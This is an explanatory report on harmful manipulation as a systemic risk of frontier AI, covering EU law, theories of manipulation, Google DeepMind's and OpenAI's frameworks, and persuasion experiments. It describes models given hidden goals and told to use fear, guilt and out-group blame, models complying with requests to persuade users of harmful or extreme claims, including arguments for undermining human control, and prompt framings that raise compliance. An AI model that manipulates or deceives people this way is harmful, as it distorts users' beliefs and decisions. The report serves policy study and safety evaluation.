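# Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of frontier AI

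## What counts as harmful manipulation in EU law and in theory

European Union regulators use "harmful manipulation" to mean the risk that an advanced AI model will help somebody distort what large numbers of people, or a few powerful people, believe and do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists it among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over the model, and cyber offence. Manipulation is harder to separate from legitimate activity than, for example, making a nerve agent, because politicians, advertisers, doctors and friends persuade people every day. A regulator therefore has to say which kinds of persuasion become dangerous when an AI model does the persuading.

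The Code was drawn up under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk.

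Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the products and services that others build on the model. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

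The Act leaves the detail of compliance to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, had independent chairs and vice-chairs draft it. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), these chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, report 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission credits 13 experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders. Signing the code is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, and "the Code" from here on means that chapter.

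### The definition and its parts

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This distortion targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

"Enabling" means the model need not do the manipulating itself. The definition covers both a political consultant who uses a model to write ten thousand tailored messages and a model that pursues an aim of its own in conversation. "Strategic" implies that somebody or something is pursuing a goal, which excludes honest error. It is less clear whether the term covers a chatbot that gradually moves millions of users towards one opinion, without anyone planning it, because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

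The definition covers distortion of either behaviour or beliefs. A campaign that keeps people at home on election day without changing their political opinions would count, and so would one that changes opinions nobody acts on. The definition is narrower about targets, which must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A fraudster who uses a model to steal one pensioner's savings does serious harm, but the pensioner is neither a large population nor, in the ordinary sense, a high-stakes decision-maker. A finance minister presumably is, and manipulating one in a single conversation could be enough, because the minister's later decisions can affect many people.

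The appendix adds that the risk includes "significantly enhancing" capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in multi-turn interactions and where people do not know of the influence or "cannot reasonably detect" it. In a multi-turn interaction, a model can answer objections and learn about the person over several exchanges. The word "particularly" means that both features make the risk more serious but neither is required, so an openly labelled message that a million people read once could still qualify. The appendix also identifies threats to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

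The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed "persuasion and manipulation" among six risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list was close to final. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy that the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on that draft, lists the same four risks as the final Code. Dropping "persuasion" from the heading suggests that the drafters meant to exclude ordinary persuasion, but persuasion is still the first of the three means in the definition itself.

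The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", but it does not define manipulation, persuasion or distortion. Academics usually define persuasion as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. On that definition, the list of means excludes almost nothing, and only the word "distortion" separates a propaganda operation from a public health campaign.

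Calling influence a distortion requires a baseline, an undistorted state to compare against. One possible baseline is accuracy, on which people's beliefs are distorted when they end up further from the truth. This suits beliefs about vaccines much better than beliefs about elections, where people disagree mostly about what matters rather than what is true. Another is the quality of people's reasoning, on which influence distorts when it impairs their ability to weigh things up, whatever they conclude. A third is what people would have believed or done without the influence, but this would count all successful canvassing as distortion.

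EU lawyers have standard methods for resolving such gaps. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code by its ordinary wording, by surrounding text and related law, and by purpose. The ordinary meaning of "distortion" does not indicate which baseline to use, but related law does. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices defines materially distorting a consumer's behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques uses nearly the same wording. Purpose supports a wider reading, since the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret everything in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. The reading from related law still looks the most defensible, because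 it does not treat ordinary campaigning as distortion, but the Code does not require signatories to adopt it.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation also begin with impaired reasoning. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening that examination, and the accounts differ over how it does so.

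*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decision by finding and exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. The influence works because the person does not see it. This account fits digital platforms well, because they hold data about users' weak points and users have stopped noticing the interface. The Code similarly refers to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. One objection is that some manipulation is not hidden. For example, a relative can successfully use guilt to pressure someone while being entirely open about it.

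Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, locates the wrong of manipulation in what the manipulator is trying to do. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, and defines manipulation as trying to move another person's levers away from their ideal settings. The ideal settings are what the influencer thinks the other person should believe, want or feel. Making a friend afraid of a real danger is therefore fine, but making them afraid of something one knows to be harmless is manipulation. The definition doesn't require secrecy, so it covers a relative who openly guilt-trips someone. It also implies that two people can say the same words to the same effect and only one of them manipulates, depending on what each sincerely thinks. This makes the definition hard to apply when testing a language model, because it is disputed whether models have sincere views at all.

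*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) treats manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. An evaluator can look for this in a transcript without establishing what the model intends. The paper also distinguishes process harm, the wrong done by the manipulative method itself even if the person ends up no worse off, from outcome harm, the damage that follows when the influence succeeds.

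Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. A chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten someone into getting a useful medical check does process harm and perhaps some good. If it uses sound arguments to persuade someone to make a ruinous investment, it does outcome harm without process harm. In the Code's definition, "distortion" and "cannot reasonably detect" concern the method, while the references to large populations and democratic processes concern the result. The text does not state whether a signatory must find both kinds of harm.

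### A chatbot that states only true facts

Suppose a political party runs a chatbot in the weeks before an election. Everything it says is true. When asked about housing, it says how many homes the party's councils built but omits the library closures that paid for them. When asked about the rival party, it describes two real scandals and nothing else. It holds half a million conversations and wins votes. The case is realistic because factual claims are among the things that most change people's views in experiments on AI persuasion.

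If the chatbot introduces itself as the party's, it probably isn't manipulative under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test, because voters know they are hearing a partisan and can discount accordingly. If it poses as a neutral voting guide, the same sentences become manipulation, because the selection only works while it stays hidden. On Noggle's account, the label matters less than what the campaign manager believes. Omitting the closures is persuasion if the manager thinks them irrelevant, but manipulation if the manager thinks voters ought to weigh them and hopes they will not. El-Sayed and colleagues ask whether the omissions add up to misrepresentation. They hardly do in an openly partisan pitch, but they do when a voter asks for both sides and gets a selective answer.

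Most of the Code's elements are clearly present: a strategy, a large population and persuasion. Deception may be present too, because the glossary's test is whether the behaviour systematically produces false beliefs, and true sentences can do that. A voter who concludes that the homes cost nothing has formed a false belief from accurate statements. But a voter might instead end up with only true beliefs and a lopsided sense of which ones matter. Whether that counts as distortion depends on the baseline. The chatbot distorts the voter's judgement if the baseline is the voter's unaided opinion, but if it is the voter's ability to reason, the disguised version distorts and the openly labelled one mostly does not.

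A signatory that tests its model for this risk has to decide whether partisan persuasion using true claims counts as manipulation before it can interpret its results. The decision is easier when the sponsor is hidden, because hidden sponsorship impairs judgement on almost any account. When the sponsor is disclosed, the persuasion resembles what human campaigns already do. If it is worse when a machine does it in half a million conversations, the reason must be scale, which the theories of manipulation do not address.

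### The ban in Article 5

The AI Act also prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

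The last condition, significant harm, limits the ban the most. Recital 29 of the Act gives examples of such harm: important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. It adds that the provider need not have intended the harm, and that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban applies only when all the conditions are met, and it does not cover lawful persuasion, which works openly and respects the person's autonomy. The ban would probably not cover the party's chatbot. The open version does not impair anyone's judgement very much, and even a vote changed by the disguised version is hard to classify as harm to health or finances, though the recital's list is only illustrative.

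Article 5 and the Code therefore cover different cases. Article 5 applies when someone uses an AI system to deploy a prohibited technique on people and harm has occurred or is likely. The Code applies to a model before anyone has misused it, and requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The fraud against the single pensioner may fall under Article 5 without meeting the Code's definition, while only the Code covers a model that is highly capable of political persuasion but that nobody has yet exploited. The penalties also differ. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, and €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models. In both cases the higher figure applies.

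Lawmakers have since written bans that come closer to risk management. Since 2 December 2026 Article 5 has also covered systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks these bans if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Capability alone does not trigger the bans. A similar test for manipulation would be harder to write, because a filter can recognise a prohibited image far more reliably than an illegitimate argument.

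### What signatories must do

For each of the four risks, a signatory first writes risk scenarios, which describe how the model might cause the harm. For manipulation, one scenario might be an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign to sway a public, in which a foreign ministry poses as thousands of voters. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

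The evaluations that follow must be at least state of the art. The Code's examples of methods include red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Evaluators must draw out the model's full ability, at least matching what the relevant misusers could achieve. In the fake-voter scenario, that means giving the model the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that a competent propaganda office would have. Simply asking a safety-trained chatbot to do the task would understate the risk. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

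The signatory then compares results with "systemic risk tiers" that it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. For most risks, a signatory can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. Measure 4.1 does not allow this for the four specified risks, so a signatory must define measurable tiers for manipulation even if it thinks manipulation is hard to measure. A tier may include the model's propensity, meaning how often it resorts to manipulative tactics, but only in addition to capability.

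Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* makes an exception if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter for manipulation, because evaluators need both significant expertise in the risk and technical skill in testing models, and fewer people have both for persuasion than for cybersecurity. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

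The company must include all this in a Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. It must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It must also report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved: two for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Election manipulation is not listed separately, so it would have to be reported as a breach of fundamental-rights law. If the campaign is covert, the company may never learn of it, and the reporting period would then never begin.

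Data from real use could narrow that gap. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed this on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessment alongside tests before release. Such data is arguably more useful for manipulation than for the other risks, because laboratory tests do not show effects on a population.

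### Who signed, and how enforcement stands

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the manipulation duties. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still meet the obligation in Article 55, but has to prove compliance some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes opting out of a chapter as losing an easier way to prove compliance.

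Until August 2026 none of this carried a penalty. On 2 August the AI Office gained powers to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission named harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must address. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The AI Office seems not to have issued any fines by the autumn, and it is still unknown how it will interpret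 "distortion".

### Too vague, or not a frontier risk

Critics raise two objections to the category. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the mention of democratic processes but finds the language abstract and lacking in "actionable clarity". It asks for named threats, such as personalised political advertisements, deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, and fabricated election content. The second objection is that manipulation does not require a frontier model, since propagandists managed without AI and a small, freely downloadable model can already write a convincing fake news story. If so, the risk fails the first condition of Article 3(65), that it be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

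Addressing the first complaint as EPD proposes would strengthen the second. A cloned voice that gives the wrong polling date is a concrete example, but cheap tools can produce it. Manipulation that might be specific to frontier models is harder to picture. It would involve long conversations with millions of people at once, each adapted to the person and better argued than a human campaigner could manage. The Code's emphasis on multi-turn interaction and "significantly enhancing" capabilities fits this kind of manipulation, but is less concrete than EPD wants.

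The chairs came closest to replying in the statement that accompanied the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The recitals add that, in case of doubt, signatories should read the appendix in light of Article 3(65). This is a sound answer to the fear that the Code will cover every chatbot that writes slogans, but it does not show that manipulation is a risk specific to frontier capabilities. Showing that would require evidence that more capable models are markedly better at changing minds. Developers have also disagreed about the category. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to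 its own framework five months later.

As drafters, Oliver and colleagues accepted that commitments might be general, but they wanted providers to understand clearly how to meet the specific measures. The duty to define measurable tiers is one of those measures, and EPD is right that it is too vague. One signatory could count how many people change their minds after talking to its model, another could count how many change their minds for bad reasons, and both could claim to have measured harmful manipulation.

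## How AI companies set thresholds and test their models

Google DeepMind measures a model's efficacy, which is how many people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it, compared with people who did not talk to it. It also measures the model's propensity to use manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The company relies mainly on efficacy when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

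### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), capabilities at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when people talk to it, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

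The CCL is narrower than the Code's definition because it requires distortion of both beliefs and behaviour, while the Code covers distortion of either. The CCL also concerns people who talk to the model themselves. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as covering "direct human-AI interactions". The Code covers the political consultant with ten thousand tailored messages, but the CCL seems not to, because the voters who read the messages never talk to the model.

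Google DeepMind labels the CCL "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April 2026, still uses the label.

For each CCL the company also recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy without its safeguards. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 recommends "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. The company recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

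The company gives two reasons for stopping at a moderate security level: harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly, and society can defend itself. Stricter security would also slow innovation. The first reason fits a gradual drift in public opinion better than a campaign in the week before an election. The second depends on somebody noticing the campaign, which is difficult if it is covert. Version 3.1 recommends the same level for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear CCL and for the cyber CCL, so it does not treat manipulation as a lesser risk.

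### From test to safeguard

Before a new frontier model's first general release, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations". Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users would add, then compare the results with an alert threshold. The company sets this threshold a little below the critical capability level (CCL) so that it has warning before a later model reaches the CCL.

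If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks. Under version 3.1, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

A model that reaches the CCL needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before the company releases the model to outsiders. That body may take rival models into account, because one more release adds little risk if another company already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is reasonable for any single release, but if every company adopts it, each can use the others' models to justify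 releasing its own.

Google DeepMind does not publish a number for its manipulation alert threshold in either version of its framework or in its Gemini 3 Pro report. When the company reports that a model stayed below the threshold, outsiders cannot check how far below it was.

### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the CCL to that model. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers then tested whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

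Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both affected people more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The company reported that the results did not come near the alert thresholds and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when the researchers only asked it to help a simulated user reach a decision, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

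FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, disputes how much that last finding means. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between the two models, but some margins of error were so wide that even a doubling could not be statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive and the study was too small to show it.

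That conclusion is a little too strong, because such wide margins are also compatible with no improvement. But the complaint about sample size is a good one, since an early warning test that cannot detect a doubling is likely to miss the kind of change it is meant to catch. Whether a model reaches the CCL depends on how manipulative it is, regardless of how it compares with the previous model, so the decisive comparison was with the unpublished threshold.

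### A study of 10,101 people

In March 2026 the company published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Every participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments this might be their support for letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

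- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent information.
- The control group read flip cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

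Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and faced choices that appeared to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. The researchers told them at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the chatbot group and the card readers. If 20% of card readers switch sides, their odds of switching are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds in the chatbot group are twice as high, or 0.5. One person then switches for every two who do not, so the share who switch is about 33%, not 40%.

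The table shows how many people switched sides, counting only those who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages are calculated from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues publish.

| Topic | Flip cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (odds ratio 1.83) | 49% (odds ratio 2.10) |
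| Finance | 35% | 62% (odds ratio 3.05) | 65% (odds ratio 3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (odds ratio 0.79, not significant) | 55% (odds ratio 1.42) |

The effects on policy and finance are large for a short conversation. Whether they cross the alert threshold depends on where it is set, and no number has been published. At a hypothetical threshold of an odds ratio of 3 for switching sides, the finance results would have crossed it and the policy results would not have.

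Behaviour changed less than opinion. In the policy experiments, 34% of card readers signed a petition on the favoured side, against about 40% of those who talked to a model. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, 52% of card readers staked a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, against 60% and 62% in the two chatbot groups. The health experiments found no significant effect on behaviour. Since the CCL requires substantial change in behaviour as well as beliefs, these smaller effects matter at least as much as those in the table.

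The comparison with flip cards can understate or overstate a model's effect. The cards were one-sided, so the effect compared with reading nothing would probably be larger than the ratios suggest. But a real campaign without AI has canvassers, phone banks and advertisements, and a model that is more persuasive than six flip cards may not be more persuasive than those.

The cards' persuasiveness also varied by topic. They were unusually persuasive in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants in the health conversations also found the model repetitive and less helpful, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The low health ratios may be due as much to persuasive cards and a less helpful model as to any resistance to manipulation.

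Results also did not carry over reliably from one country to another. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. This weakens the earlier safety decision on Gemini 3 Pro, which relied on an efficacy test with participants from one country. The larger study did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not settle the dispute with FAR.AI.

### More tactics, not reliably more success

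To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model read the policy conversations and mark eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and blaming an out-group. The second model marked at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

These rates are approximate. The marking model's labels matched those of experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. They matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set the researchers had deliberately filled with difficult cases. Experts and ordinary raters barely agreed on such cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure because the same model marked both groups.

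The choice of test users also affects the results. When simulated users replaced the human participants, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Simulated users are much cheaper than real people, but a company that relied on them could reach very different conclusions about its model.

When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics in over three times as many responses, but in the policy experiments it was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. People tended to move less towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

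Instructions to manipulate did make a difference in health, where they raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance, where they made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held. Manipulative tactics may therefore be effective in some settings, but a company cannot infer how many people's minds a model will change by counting the tactics in its transcripts.

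A high efficacy score also doesn't show that a model manipulated people. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who was persuaded, including those persuaded for good reasons. They suggest that people in the finance experiments may have changed their minds partly because a conversation helped them understand the funds better than cards did. If so, some of the largest effects in the study reflect rational persuasion, and a model that simply explains things well could trigger an alert threshold based on efficacy alone.

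### What the tests leave out

All these experiments put one person in a text chat with one model. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. They tested neither the use of models to write campaign material nor highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. The Code's definition includes large populations, personalised targeting and high-stakes decision-makers. Paid participants on a research platform are a poor substitute for such decision-makers.

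Some of the gap is unavoidable, because researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm to see whether a model is capable of it. They have to measure small, low-stakes changes and then judge their combined effect across millions of conversations. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She says the company plans to study audio, video and images, as well as models that can act on a user's behalf. This would make individual interactions more realistic, but it would not show what happens when people influenced by a model then influence one another.

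### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI tracked this risk earlier than Google DeepMind and then stopped. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, lists three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion.

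According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new version of OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion could easily fail some of these tests, because propaganda is old and its effects are hard to measure and usually build up slowly. Google DeepMind also thinks the harm would come slowly, but it used that point to argue for moderate security and kept the category.

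OpenAI says it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support the ban, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. I-COM's *OpenAI* reports that, instead of tests before release, the company relies on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitors for violations afterwards.

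Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, and other companies' frameworks lacked it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously disagreed. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

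The difficulties with the Gemini tests support his point about evaluation. They support his conclusion less strongly, because terms of service work only if the company can identify the people who break them. Detecting a campaign spread across many ordinary-looking accounts after release may be harder than measuring a model's persuasiveness beforehand. A company also can't learn from its terms of service whether its next model will be much more persuasive than the last.

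OpenAI has since had to return to the category in another form. As a signatory to the Code, it must assess harmful manipulation and define measurable risk tiers for it, regardless of which risks its own framework tracks. The risk tiers section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside the other three risks the Code specifies. Anthropic, also a signatory, has the same duty.

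### Which models agree to persuade

FAR.AI tests how willing models are to persuade people of harmful claims, because a model can be very persuasive and still refuse to help a terrorist recruiter. It instructs models to persuade a user of a given claim and counts how often they try. The claims range from harmless opinions about food to support for terrorism. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade users on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics, although leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime.

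Kowal and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics close to 0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%.

The Gemini figure depends heavily on the prompt and on how much the model reasons. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one presenting the task as research and the other urging the model to try as hard as it could. It was about 90% when the model did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot. Google DeepMind's report on the model describes an outside test with about 75,000 prompts, on subjects including radicalisation and harm to democracy, in which overtly harmful answers were rare. Both results can be right if the model refuses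 openly dangerous requests but complies when the same content is presented as a persuasion exercise.

FAR.AI's test does not measure whether anyone would be convinced, and the researchers say they could not ethically test this on such topics. It also does not bear directly on Google DeepMind's CCL, which concerns what a model could do without safeguards. But the low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can train models to refuse extreme requests. Developers have made much less progress on material closer to ordinary politics. The same two models refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the claim was a conspiracy theory or an argument for undermining human control.

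## How far AI changes minds in experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same basic design as Google DeepMind's. Researchers measure people's views, have some of them talk to a model that argues for one side, and then measure everyone's views again. The comparison group usually has no conversation or chats with a model about something neutral, rather than reading flip cards as in DeepMind's experiment. If the first group ends up at 60 out of 100 on average and the comparison group at 50, the conversation had an effect of 10 percentage points.

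*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, is probably the largest study of this kind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. The conversations shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% more effective, so conversation itself contributed to the effect.

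### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers call the features they varied "levers". The table gives each lever's effect on opinion and on the share of the model's factual claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate.

| Lever | Comparison | Effect on opinion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 points | Larger models more accurate, if trained alike |
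| Developer's later training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training for persuasion | Open Llama models with and without a reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Prompting | Instruction to use facts and evidence against a basic instruction | +2.3 points | −16 points (GPT-4o of March 2025, against other prompts) |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | +0.4 points | – |

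Model size had the clearest effect among open models given identical chat training. Among models that companies had finished training themselves, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, thought to be considerably larger, shifted them by 10.5.

To make models more persuasive, the researchers first trained them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no significant difference. They then built a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models but only 0.6 points for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too alike for the choice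 to matter.

The prompts covered eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that human campaigners favour, moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out personal experiences), were less effective than the basic instruction.

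### Why personal data adds so little

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways, none of which increased persuasion by more than one point. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on data that also included nine demographic and political details, and gave all of this information to the reward model.

Earlier work gave personalisation a larger role. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) studied messages written to fit the reader's psychological profile. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) gave the model personal data about the people it debated.

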